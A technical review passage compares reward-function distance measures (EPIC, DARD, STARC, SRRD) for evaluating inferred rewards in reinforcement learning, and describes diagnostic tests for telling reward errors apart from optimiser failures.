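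Gleave and colleagues report that EPIC's ranking of the four inferred rewards changed under only one of these distributions, but their figures show changes under two. In the tiny square, the preference reward ranked first and the regression reward third. With the policy that heads for the wrong corner, the two AIRL rewards swapped places. EPIC did not expose the mirage under any of the four distributions, and never gave it a distance above 43.

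The canonical reward also depends on teleporting moves, whatever the coverage distribution, because m(s) averages over moves from s to random states. Nyanhongo and colleagues calculate that a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 possible transitions if the agent can jump between any two cells, but fewer than 400 if it moves one cell at a time. A reward network outputs a number for the teleporting transitions too, but the training data contain no evidence about them.

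An error in the reward for one transition has little effect on EPIC if its averages cover many transitions. With nine cells and five actions, all equally likely, an error of 10 in one transition's reward changes the shaping that EPIC adds to any transition by at most 0.25. Errors on most of the impossible transitions can together change the shaping much more, even if the reward is accurate for every move the agent can make.

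The problem is worse when the experimenter has only a log of recorded rewards and can't query the reward function for other transitions. EPIC's standard estimate divides the sum of the recorded rewards by the number of transitions in a complete set, so missing transitions distort the average. Nyanhongo and colleagues simulated this with eight states and a reward of 1 for every transition, plus random shaping. The canonical reward should be close to zero whatever the shaping. Over 1,000 simulations, the standard deviation of the canonical reward for one transition was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

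## Reward distances that take the dynamics into account

EPIC's canonical form includes the inferred reward for impossible moves, where a reward network's outputs are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) showed that these outputs can dominate the comparison and proposed a distance that mostly avoids them.

### Replacing random states with reachable ones

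Their dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD) requires a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The model can be a simulator or a network trained on recorded transitions. DARD replaces each reward with

C_T(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')],

where A is a random action, S' is a state that the model predicts after s, and S'' is a state that it predicts after s'. EPIC's formula also adds three averages to the original reward, but it draws the states at random from the whole data set.

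| Term | Moves that EPIC averages over | Moves that DARD averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Added, times γ | From s' to any state | From s' to a state that can follow s' |
| Subtracted | From s to any state | From s to a state that can follow s |
| Subtracted, times γ | Between any two states | From a state that can follow s to a state that can follow s' |

Both methods then compute the Pearson distance between the transformed rewards over the coverage distribution.

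Potential shaping still cancels, because the potentials of s, s', S' and S'' each appear twice with opposite signs. The cancellation doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, so two rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling look the same even under a bad model.

The average in the last row of the table can still include impossible moves. Suppose an agent on a line can move at most one cell per step, and it moves from cell 1 to cell 2. It can reach cell 0 from cell 1 and cell 3 from cell 2, so the average includes a jump from cell 0 to cell 3. In EPIC, a jump could cross the whole line. Wulfe's group expected a network to make smaller errors on the short jump because that jump is closer to the transitions the network learned from.

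### An arm and a crowd of balls

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated tasks. In Reacher, a jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Bouncing Balls, an agent crosses a scene full of randomly moving balls. They repeated the process, from collecting the data to training a policy on each reward, with five random seeds.

The table shows the Reacher results, with distances from the true reward multiplied by 1,000. The regression reward is a network fitted to a shaped version of the true reward. The shuffled version was trained on random pairs of states, like those EPIC averages over. The noisy reward, written by hand, equals the shaped true reward on possible transitions and is random on impossible ones.

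| Reward | DARD, random coverage | EPIC, random coverage | DARD, expert coverage | EPIC, expert coverage | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Noisy on impossible transitions | 0 | 529 | 0 | 221 | 83.4 |
| Regression, shuffled | 30.9 | 27.3 | 130 | 60.8 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 49.7 | 182 | 184 | 175 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 63.5 | 165 | 251 | 170 | 32.8 |

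Under random coverage, EPIC puts the preference reward (165) closer to the true reward than the regression reward (182), although the policy trained on the preference reward earned less (32.8 versus 82.3). The standard errors of the EPIC distances are 3.9 and 10.8, so the results show that EPIC failed to distinguish the rewards, but are weaker evidence that it reliably ranks them wrongly. DARD ranks them correctly, and the gap between its distances is nearly five times the gap's standard error.

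Even so, a DARD distance alone doesn't show whether a reward is good enough. Of two rewards with distances of 49.7 and 63.5, one works as well as the true reward and the other loses most of the return. The good regression reward has a distance of 184 under expert coverage, far more than the failed preference reward has under random coverage. DARD distances are therefore comparable only when they come from the same coverage distribution.

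EPIC did much worse in Bouncing Balls. It gave the regression reward a distance of 690, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05, although the policy trained on that reward earned more than the one trained on the true reward. DARD gave it 28.4. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen inputs, including the squared distance between successive positions, that make a network unreliable on impossible transitions. The result therefore doesn't show how often EPIC fails this badly.

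Training the regression reward on shuffled pairs reduced its EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls to 14.4. This only works if someone can supply the true reward for impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting. A program can compute that reward, but a person can hardly judge what it should be.

### When neighbouring rewards are nearly equal

Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly when all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward. Suppose a reward rises steadily from −1 to 0 over 100 cells, and a network learns it with errors of about 0.01. The errors are 1% of the range, so they barely affect EPIC. But DARD subtracts the rewards of neighbouring moves, which leaves differences of about 0.01, the same size as the errors.

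This happened in the point maze that Gleave and colleagues had used. A regression reward had a distance of 14.8 under EPIC and 195 under DARD, or 34.2 and 480 with expert coverage. When the researchers made each time step five times longer, so that neighbouring rewards differed more, the DARD distances fell to 16.3 and 47.5. They had lengthened the time steps in Reacher and added a bonus for reaching the target for the same reason, so DARD's good results there come from a task adapted to suit it.

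Errors in the transition model can also hide real differences between rewards. If a driving model never predicts a collision, DARD may treat two rewards that differ only on collisions as equivalent, unless the recorded data include collisions. In Reacher, a learned model lowered the regression reward's distance under expert coverage from 184 to 143 but did not change the order of the rewards. The model overestimated the size of movements near the target, so it missed many of the borderline cases where the rewards disagreed.

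### Removing next-state redistribution as well

DARD uses the dynamics to choose which transitions to average over, but it still treats two rewards as different when they differ only by next-state redistribution. Skalse and colleagues point out that DARD's transformed reward isn't a shaped version of the original, because its last term depends on both s and s'. The transformed reward may therefore rank policies differently from the original. Wulfe's group did not prove a regret bound for DARD.

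In 2023, Skalse's group proposed a family of distances called STARC, short for standardised reward comparison. A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. A linear canonicalisation maps all rewards that differ only by potential shaping and next-state redistribution to a single representative.
2. Dividing the result by its size removes the effect of positive scaling.
3. A metric measures the distance between the two results.

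The most practical canonicalisation is the value-adjusted form,

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')],

where the average is over the next states S' that can follow action a in state s. V(s) is the return that some fixed policy would earn from s under the reward R. The experimenter can choose any policy, such as one that acts at random, but must use the same one for both rewards. The canonical reward is the advantage of each action, meaning how much the agent gains by taking it once and then following the fixed policy.

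For example, an environment might have two rooms, X and Y, and a discount factor of 0.5. The agent can stay, or toss a coin that sends it to either room with equal probability. The true reward is 1 for every step that ends in Y. A second reward is the same, except that it adds 4 when a toss sends the agent to X and subtracts 4 when a toss sends it to Y. These changes average to zero, so they don't affect the ranking of policies. A third reward gives 1 for staying and 0 for tossing.

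If the fixed policy always stays, its value under the true reward is 0 in X and 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 in Y. Tossing in X gives an average reward of 0.5 and a discounted future value averaging 0.5 × (0 + 2)/2 = 0.5. Subtracting the value of X gives a canonical reward of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1. For tossing in Y, the same calculation gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −1.

| | True reward | Redistributed reward | Reward for staying |
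|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical value of staying in X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Canonical value of tossing in X | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Canonical value of staying in Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Canonical value of tossing in Y | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| STARC distance from the true reward | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| EPIC distance | 0 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| DARD distance | 0 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

The STARC distances scale rewards using their Euclidean length, then take half the Euclidean distance between the results. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also halves the distance, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The EPIC distances give equal weight to every combination of state, action and next state, and the DARD distances use the transitions of a random policy.

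EPIC and DARD both place the harmless redistributed reward further from the true reward than the reward for staying. Starting in X, a policy trained on the reward for staying never leaves and gets a true return of 0, while the best policy gets 1.33.

### Upper and lower bounds on regret

Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance limits regret from both sides. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under the true and the inferred reward, and let d be the distance between the two rewards. If the inferred reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, the upper bound is

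J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d.

The left side is the true return lost by switching from π₁ to π₂. The bracketed term is the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so the theorem limits this loss as a share of that gap. The constant U depends on the environment and the version of STARC, but not on the rewards.

The lower bound guarantees that, for at least one pair of policies, switching from one to the other is an improvement under the inferred reward but causes a loss of at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d, where L is another positive constant. A large distance therefore always means that some such switch causes real harm.

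That harm may not affect a fully optimised policy. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, and the inferred reward swaps B and C. An agent that optimises fully still chooses A. But an agent that moves only from B to C, which is an improvement under the inferred reward, loses half the achievable range of true reward. The STARC distance is positive because such a loss is possible, which matters if training may stop early or A may be unavailable.

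Both bounds have a geometric explanation. Each policy makes each transition with some discounted frequency, which counts later occurrences less. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that transition. Once canonicalisation has removed the parts of a reward function that no policy can influence, the reward function points in one direction in the space of possible frequencies. Every STARC distance between two reward functions is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the angle between their directions.

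The bounds also make STARC unique in a limited sense, because if two distances both have upper and lower bounds of this kind, each is at most a constant multiple of the other. They agree on which rewards have distance zero but can rank other rewards differently. For example, if the constant is two in each direction, distances of 0.1 and 0.3 by one measure could be 0.2 and 0.15 by the other.

STARC distances have an explicit formula, which makes them useful in proofs. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a STARC distance to study how sensitive the inferred reward is to errors in the model of the demonstrator.

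### How well the distances track regret

The 2023 experiment compared 223 measures in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and 0.856 for the value-adjusted STARC distance with the same Euclidean scaling. In a linear fit, the STARC distance accounts for about 73% of the variation in regret and DARD for about 61%.

The choice of scaling and metric also affected the correlation. Replacing the Euclidean length with a sum of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. Combining EPIC's canonicalisation with norms based on the largest value lowered EPIC's correlation from 0.778 to 0.052. The value-adjusted canonicalisation did better than EPIC's for 40 of 42 combinations.

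Some of STARC's advantage may come from ignoring impossible transitions. A version that removed shaping but not redistribution did as well as full STARC when it weighted each transition by its probability. Skalse and colleagues suggest that weighting has a similar effect to removing redistribution, because it gives impossible transitions no weight.

Estimates in larger environments are much less accurate. In Reacher, Skalse's group estimated STARC distances from samples and did not halve them, so the distances could range from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards would be about 1.41 apart.

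| Reward compared with the true one | Exact or expected distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| Extra, less important target | Small | 1.26 |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| True reward with its sign reversed | 2 | 1.71 |

The ranking is right, but an equivalent reward gets a distance of 0.90. Skalse and colleagues attribute the inflated values to noise that always adds to the distance, but that doesn't explain why the estimate for the reversed reward is too low. Noise that weakens every correlation would explain both errors more simply, because it would pull all the distances towards 1.41. Until someone reduces this noise, experimenters can use such estimates to rank rewards, but shouldn't put them into a regret bound.

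### One environment or all of them

Skalse and colleagues also criticise EPIC's regret bound because it grows with the overall size of the true reward, which can be very large even when the agent's choices hardly affect its return.

Suppose an agent presses a left or right button at each step, and a coin then lands heads or tails at random. The true reward is 10 for heads and −10 for tails, plus 1 for pressing left. The inferred reward is the same, except that the extra 1 is for pressing right. Most of the variation in both rewards comes from the coin, so their correlation is 0.995 and their EPIC distance is only 0.05. Yet a policy trained on the inferred reward always presses right, so it earns none of the true reward that the agent can control. The STARC distance between the two rewards is 1, the maximum.

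EPIC's bound still holds here because it allows regret in proportion to the reward's size, which is about 10. Skalse's group extended the bound from optimal policies to any pair of policies, but they argue that it measures the wrong thing, because the return an agent loses should be judged as a fraction of what it could have gained.

They also prove that EPIC has no lower bound, because two rewards can be a positive distance apart even if they rank all policies the same way under any dynamics. For example, this can happen in a world with only one action, where there is only one policy to rank.

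The criticisms are correct for a fixed environment, but EPIC is meant to cover environments whose dynamics the experimenter doesn't know. If the agent in the target environment can also choose how the coin lands, both rewards lead it to choose heads. The policy trained on the inferred reward then loses 1 per step, about 5% of the possible range of 21. In that environment, the EPIC distance of 0.05 is a better guide to this loss than the STARC distance of 1 computed in the source environment.

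The opposite mistake is more dangerous. In the two-room world, the STARC distance between the true and the redistributed reward is 0. Suppose that in the target environment a toss always lands in X, and the agent starts in Y. The redistributed reward then gives 4 for every toss, so a retrained policy keeps tossing. Its true return is 0, while staying in Y would earn 2. This failure could be anticipated from the EPIC distance of 0.89, but not from the STARC distance computed in the source environment.

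DARD has the same limitation when its transition model describes the source environment. Wulfe et al. assume that the dynamics will stay similar, and they trained and tested policies in the same environments. Skalse et al. also measured regret under the same dynamics they used to compute the STARC distances. Neither study tested how well the distances predict regret after the dynamics change.

Skalse and colleagues don't regard this dependence as a serious limitation, because an experimenter can use the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be tested. This works well in the two-room example, where using the target's dynamics raises the STARC distance from 0 to 0.85. But the experimenter must be able to sample from the target environment or simulate it. An engineer who knows which building a robot will work in can do this, but someone who releases a reward for others to use in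 unknown buildings can't, and needs a distance that doesn't assume particular dynamics.

### Comparing rewards from sparse records

All three distances assume that the experimenter can look up the rewards for the transitions they need. Nyanhongo and colleagues developed the sparsity resilient reward distance (SRRD) in 2025 for cases where only a log of recorded rewards is available. Its canonical form is

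R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

Here S₁ contains states that follow s', and S₂ contains states that follow s. S₃ contains the starting states of all recorded transitions, and S₄ the states that follow them. S₅ follows S₁, and S₆ follows S₂. Every potential again appears twice with opposite signs, so shaping cancels when all the rewards are available.

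The design makes missing rewards less harmful. In the first six terms, each next state follows naturally from the state before it, so the log is likely to contain many of these transitions. The last two terms mix states from different parts of the log, but they include all the transitions from the fourth and fifth averages in the formula, so the log is likely to contain at least a few of their transitions.

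A theorem bounds the shaping that remains in each canonical reward, relative to the largest value the reward could take. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward, the bound is M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. SRRD's advantage over DARD is less impressive than it looks, because the theorem divides the remaining shaping by the number of terms in each formula. SRRD has eight terms and DARD has four, which would account for the whole factor of two.

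Nyanhongo's group compared two logs from equivalent rewards in 20-by-20 grids, so an accurate distance should be near zero. In tests with random jumps between cells, using 1 to 2,000 recorded runs, SRRD approached zero with less data than the other methods. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the logs covered less than 10% of all conceivable transitions. EPIC was then almost as inaccurate as comparing the rewards without canonicalisation, and SRRD was much more accurate than either.

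They also used the distances to identify agents. They inferred or specified several rewards for each agent, then assigned each new reward to an agent according to the most similar rewards. The tests covered seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. Averaged over the 28 combinations of domain and reward type, accuracy was 67.3% without canonicalisation, 69.9% with EPIC, 70.0% with DARD and 73.6% with SRRD. SRRD was significantly better than EPIC in 22 combinations and better than DARD in 24.

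This is useful for judging whether two records of behaviour come from similar agents, but it doesn't show that SRRD predicts regret. An agent's inferred rewards may resemble one another because they share errors, and those errors would also help the classifier.

Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of these comparisons because of the computation needed to estimate values. They argue that direct distances are meant to avoid training policies, and that evaluating a policy is also iterative and can take as much computation as training one. This objection is fair for large environments, where each reward needs its own value network. But estimating the value of a fixed policy requires no exploration, and the same recorded runs can be reused for every reward. The noisy Reacher estimates suggest that accuracy is at least as big a problem as computation.

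Skalse's group suggest computing the values in a separate, easier environment. That works for potential shaping but can fail for next-state redistribution, because a change that averages to zero under one set of dynamics may not under another.

### Distances in recent experiments

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends using distance measures to evaluate reward functions without training a policy when a data set includes the true rewards. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 still used EPIC for this, despite the newer alternatives.

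*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) used EPIC to compare rewards inferred from video with hand-written ones for robot tasks. On four tasks, the paper's method produced rewards at distances of 0.47 to 0.54 from the hand-written ones, compared with 0.56 to 0.71 for older methods. Even a distance of 0.47 is a correlation of only about 0.56. The method reached 0.07 on a furniture assembly task, but the reference there was a division of the task into stages. The method learns from that kind of label, so the low distance is weaker evidence of a good reward.

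A distance can also be large because an inferred reward describes behaviour more specifically than the true one. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) inferred separate rewards for different ways of reaching the same point with an arm. Each reward penalised the other arm positions, while the true reward depended only on the fingertip, so the individual EPIC distances were high. Taking the highest of the separate rewards for each transition lowered the distance. The separate rewards may be more informative for explaining how a particular agent moves, even though they are further from the true one.

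The most worrying result for EPIC comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which studied methods that revise a reward over several rounds. The revised rewards did not move closer to the reference reward, and their EPIC distances from it did not predict how well policies trained on them scored. The rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 in one set of robot tasks and +0.08 in another, though it ranged from −0.4 to +0.4 on individual tasks.

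Coverage may be partly responsible. The 1,024 sampled transitions came from a competent policy, which rarely visits the states where a bad reward would mislead a new policy. The mirage reward in the maze went undetected for the same reason. Training speed may also matter, because EPIC ignores shaping by design, but shaping can greatly affect the score a policy reaches in a limited time. A reward can also train a policy to do the task well without being equivalent to the reference. Whatever the cause, before using this kind of EPIC distance to select rewards, an engineer should check on a few of them that it predicts the score.

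Some researchers compare rankings of whole runs instead. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) measures how similarly two rewards rank a set of trajectories, because training policies in its environments would take too many resources. The comparison covers poor runs as well as the best ones, but shaping can change the ranking if the runs start in different states. The study's stated aim is to produce rewards that agree with the true one, rather than rewards that can train policies.

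### Which distance to use

All four distances need a reference reward, either the true one or a trusted substitute. They differ in how many of the reference reward's values the experimenter must know and in what they guarantee.

| Distance | Suitable use | Values needed from both rewards | Transition model | Coverage needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | The target's dynamics are unknown | Any transition, including impossible ones | None | Every transition that may matter in the target | Upper bound on regret wherever the coverage is adequate, but usually very loose |
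| DARD | The dynamics will stay the same, and neighbouring rewards differ clearly | Possible transitions and some near them | Simulator or accurate learned model | Transitions from the environment, with a wide range of actions | Ignores shaping, but has no proven regret bound |
| STARC, value-adjusted | The experimenter can sample from the target | Transitions possible in the target | Samples from the target are enough | All states and actions in the target | Upper and lower bounds on regret in finite environments, for the dynamics used |
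| SRRD | Only a sparse log of rewards is available | Recorded transitions | None beyond the recorded transitions | A small share of transitions, with some common to both logs | Regret approaches zero with the distance if all the rewards are available, but estimates from sparse logs are approximate |

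## Interpreting a pass or a failure

A retrained policy can score badly because the inferred reward is wrong, because the optimiser failed to maximise it, or because the target environment is too hard. Gleave and colleagues call it a false negative when a good reward fails the test and a false positive when a bad one passes. An experimenter can check for both, mostly using policies the test has already produced.

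### Tracing a low score

If a retrained policy scores badly, the experimenter should first check whether the oracle does too. If so, they should change the optimiser or the target before attributing the failure to R̂. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave et al., 2020) presents a set of small tasks for testing reward learning. In one, the agent must sort four random numbers by swapping pairs. Even with the true reward, PPO fell short of expert performance in some of its 15 runs, so one poor run on this task is weak evidence against an inferred reward.

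The oracle also helps explain a drop in score between environments. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, fitted reward networks to the true rewards of two Atari games, using screens that displayed the score. They then trained PPO policies on each reward with and without the score displayed.

| Game | Oracle | Policy trained on inferred reward | Share of oracle's return |
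|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score displayed | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

In Seaquest, removing the score from the display lowered the return of the policy trained on the inferred reward by 24% and the oracle's return by 47%. The oracle's return fell even though the true reward doesn't depend on the display, so the 24% drop may not mean that the inferred reward transferred poorly. The study reports no spread for these returns, so chance may explain part of the difference.

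If the oracle succeeds, the next step is to score the reference policy and the retrained policy by the inferred reward. Ng (2022) calls this the optimization verification test in *Machine Learning Yearning*. The reference policy doesn't have to be optimal, as long as it is better than the retrained policy by the true reward. Ng's example compares a learned helicopter controller with a human pilot.

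The following numbers are invented. A robot has to deliver parcels in a warehouse with a new layout, and the experimenter measures each policy's average return over many runs.

| Policy | True return | Return under R̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, used as the reference | 80 | 60 |
| Retrained for 1 million steps | 30 | 40 |
| Retrained for 5 million steps | 20 | 75 |

After 1 million steps, the retrained policy scores lower than the oracle under both the true reward and the inferred reward R̂. The oracle scores 60 under R̂ and the policy only 40, so optimisation failed, though this doesn't show that R̂ is right. After 5 million steps, the policy scores higher than the oracle under R̂ but much lower under the true reward, so R̂ is wrong and a better optimiser would not help. If longer training had instead produced a return of 78 under the true reward and 62 under R̂, the early failure would have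 been a false negative.

Continuing to train the oracle policy on R̂ can reveal the error more quickly. If the policy's return under R̂ rises while its true return falls, R̂ is wrong. If neither return changes, R̂ may be right or the optimiser may be stuck.

The comparison between the retrained policy and the oracle is fair only if it uses the quantity that the optimiser maximised, with the same start states, discount and episode length for both. Suppose the retrained policy earns 58 under R̂ plus an entropy bonus of 5, and the oracle earns 60 plus a bonus of 1. The optimiser has worked properly, because the retrained policy's total of 63 exceeds the oracle's 61. Truncating episodes can also distort the comparison if R̂ contains potential shaping.

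When a reward fails in many target environments, the experimenter can repeat the comparison in each and count the failures due to each cause. If 19 of 20 failures come from the reward, a better optimiser can fix at most one of them.

Two more sources of error arise outside simulation. Ng's *Advice for applying Machine Learning* recommends checking the simulator first, since a controller that flies well in simulation but badly in reality suggests that the simulator is faulty. If running a new policy would be dangerous, researchers can estimate its return from records of other policies. Wulfe and colleagues warn that these estimates make it harder to tell whether an error comes from the reward or from policy training.

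### Finding what is wrong with the reward

Diagnostic tasks can help find faults in the inference method. Freire and colleagues designed tasks that each test one ability and are small enough to run many times. In one, a safe path takes two steps to a goal worth 1, while a short cut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a state worth −100. The original maximum-entropy method treats a lucky run through the short cut as something the agent could have chosen, so it may infer a reward that favours taking the risk. It did badly on this task, while maximum causal entropy IRL did well.

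The researchers also used the tasks to improve a preference-learning program whose results varied widely between runs. They suspected that its policy settled into a routine too early, so the comparisons were too similar. When they made the policy act at random 10% of the time while collecting runs to compare, its average scores stayed about the same or rose on every task. A bonus for exploring unfamiliar behaviour helped on a task with many dead ends but did badly on two tasks with large state spaces. In a single complicated task, one of these effects could have masked the other.

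These scores measure the policies that each method produced while inferring its reward. To test whether the rewards are reusable, an experimenter would have to freeze them and retrain policies on the same tasks.

Inspection is a way to look for the fault in a particular reward. Michaud and colleagues used saliency maps, which show how strongly the reward responds to small changes in each input, and occlusion maps, which show how much it changes when part of an image is blurred. They then tested their guesses with counterfactual inputs, transitions made by hand.

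In one grid, a goal block appears in one of two corners, and the true reward is 1 when the agent covers it. Saliency maps showed that the inferred reward depended almost entirely on the image after the move. The researchers guessed that the network's output depended on whether any goal was still visible, since the agent hides the goal by covering it. The inferred reward was close to 1 when they removed the goal from the image, and close to 0 when the agent covered one goal but another remained visible.

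This kind of inspection doesn't require the true reward function or a new policy. But it flags harmless differences, such as a change of scale, as readily as serious ones, such as swapping the best two states. Michaud and colleagues suggest that better tools could build on distances such as EPIC. They also warn that their methods can miss problems and so create a false sense of security.

The more recent repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also helps locate the fault, because its learned correction suggests which transitions the original reward valued wrongly. It doesn't identify them uniquely, because a preference between two complete runs constrains only their total rewards. The method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network, whereas Ng's test requires a reference better than the retrained policy.

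### How a bad reward can pass

The simplest false pass occurs when the target environment is so similar to the source environment that even an imitation policy transferred from the source scores nearly as well as the oracle.

In other targets, many wrong rewards would also produce the right behaviour. Two of the diagnostic tasks let the agent either keep moving or end the episode early. Each step is worth +1 in the first task, so the agent should continue, and −1 in the second, so it should stop. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first task and did worse than random in the second, because their training signal favoured long episodes whatever the task. A third implementation, whose signal favoured short episodes, had the opposite results.

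The preference-learning program sometimes reached expert performance on these tasks without learning anything. It compared fragments of equal length, which all had the same true return, so the comparisons contained no information and the reward network kept its random initial values. To detect such cases, an experimenter can train policies on a constant reward and on several untrained reward networks. If these policies also pass, the target doesn't test what the method has learned.

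A reward can also be wrong in states that the retrained policy never visits. Michaud and colleagues moved their goal-block reward to a grid with goals in both corners. There, the reward gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative values elsewhere, instead of the correct 1 and 0. Policies trained on it still earned almost the same true return as the oracle, because reaching a goal remained the best option. The researchers point out that an object that deleted all the goals would expose the error, because a policy trained on the inferred reward would go to that object and earn a true return of 0.

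A weak optimiser can hide an error in the same way, by never finding the state that the reward overvalues. Longer training sometimes exposes the error.

A pass shows that the inferred reward is good enough over the range of environments, optimisers and training lengths tested, but not that it is the true reward. If a reward passes in all 20 target environments drawn at random from some set, its failure rate across that set could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 100 passes and no failures, the limit is about 3%. Neither figure applies to environments outside the set.

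### Reading the results together

The table assumes that the oracle succeeds in both environments. "Distance" means EPIC distance, and "small" means small compared with the distances of other rewards measured on the same coverage distribution.

| Fit to data | Source retraining | Target retraining | Distance from true reward | Likeliest reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Pass | Pass | Small | The reward is good enough over the range tested | Try larger changes and longer training |
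| Good | Pass | Pass | Large | The rewards disagree where the policy doesn't go, or in ways that don't affect it | Build a target where the agent can reach the largest disagreements |
| Good | Pass | Fail | Large | The reward has absorbed the source dynamics, or is wrong on newly possible transitions | Score the oracle by R̂ in the target |
| Good | Pass | Fail | Small | The optimiser failed, or the coverage missed an error | Score the oracle by R̂, then add the retrained policy's transitions to the coverage |
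| Good | Fail | Fail | Large | The reward is accurate only near skilled behaviour | Add data on poor behaviour and infer again |
| Good | Fail | Fail | Small | The policy found a rare overvalued state, or the optimiser failed | Look at where the policy goes and score the oracle by R̂ |
| Good | Fail | Pass | Either | The result is due to chance, or the target blocks the way to an overvalued state | Repeat both tests with new seeds |
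| Poor | Pass | Pass | Small | The data are noisy or the model of the person is wrong, but the reward is usable | Measure how well the true reward fits the same data |
| Poor | Fail | Fail | Large | Inference failed | Run the method on diagnostic tasks |

In Gleave and colleagues' 2020 maze experiment, the regression and preference rewards had small distances and passed both tests, while the AIRL rewards had large distances and failed both. For the mirage reward, the distance measured with expert coverage was misleading, and retraining gave the correct result.

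A large distance after two passes is harder to interpret. It can be a useful warning, as with the Path and Cliff rewards, or it can come from impossible transitions that never matter. The best way to find out which is to build a target environment around the largest disagreements, if such an environment could plausibly occur.

### When nobody knows the true reward

Outside benchmarks, people can judge the retrained policy by watching it. Their ratings can also replace the true reward in the optimization verification test, because the test only requires a judgement of which of two runs is better. If people prefer the human pilot's landing but R̂ gives the controller's landing a higher return, R̂ is wrong.

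People can rate only what they see, which can mislead them. In the tomato-watering task of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, stepping on a sprinkler square makes the tomatoes look watered when they aren't. Expert ratings are also expensive. A single run in the insulin task lasts up to 5,760 steps, and the researchers simulated all their labels because collecting enough from experts would have cost too much.

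Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a guarantee that relies only on comparisons. It assumes that people compare every run of the latest policy with every run of the reference policy and rank them by regret without mistakes. It also requires the corrected reward to agree with all these rankings and each new policy to be optimal for that reward. Under these conditions, once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The reference policy may be a low standard, and the researchers acknowledge that people may not judge complete runs by regret.

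A second option is to measure the inferred reward's distance to a trusted proxy. The triangle inequality then gives both a lower and an upper limit on its distance to the true reward. If the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and the inferred reward is 0.40 from the proxy, the inferred reward is at least 0.35 from the true one. A proxy can show that a reward is far from the true one, as long as the assumed 0.05 is right, but it can't prove that a reward is safe to optimise. A reward can overvalue a state even when the distance is small, and a proxy trained on the same people's judgements may repeat their mistakes.

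The third option is to infer rewards with several methods and check whether the results agree. Gleave and colleagues suggest that inspecting one reward in a cluster of similar rewards could then provide some assurance about the others. But methods that share data can produce the same error. In another diagnostic task from Freire and colleagues, the expert starts at the root of a small tree of choices and always goes right. The learner starts on the left branch, where going right leads to −1 and going left leads to +1. Methods that inferred rewards on states and actions from the demonstrations did worse than random, because those rewards tended to favour going right. Preference learning succeeded because its comparisons included runs from the learner's own starting point. Disagreement between the two kinds of method would therefore have revealed the error.
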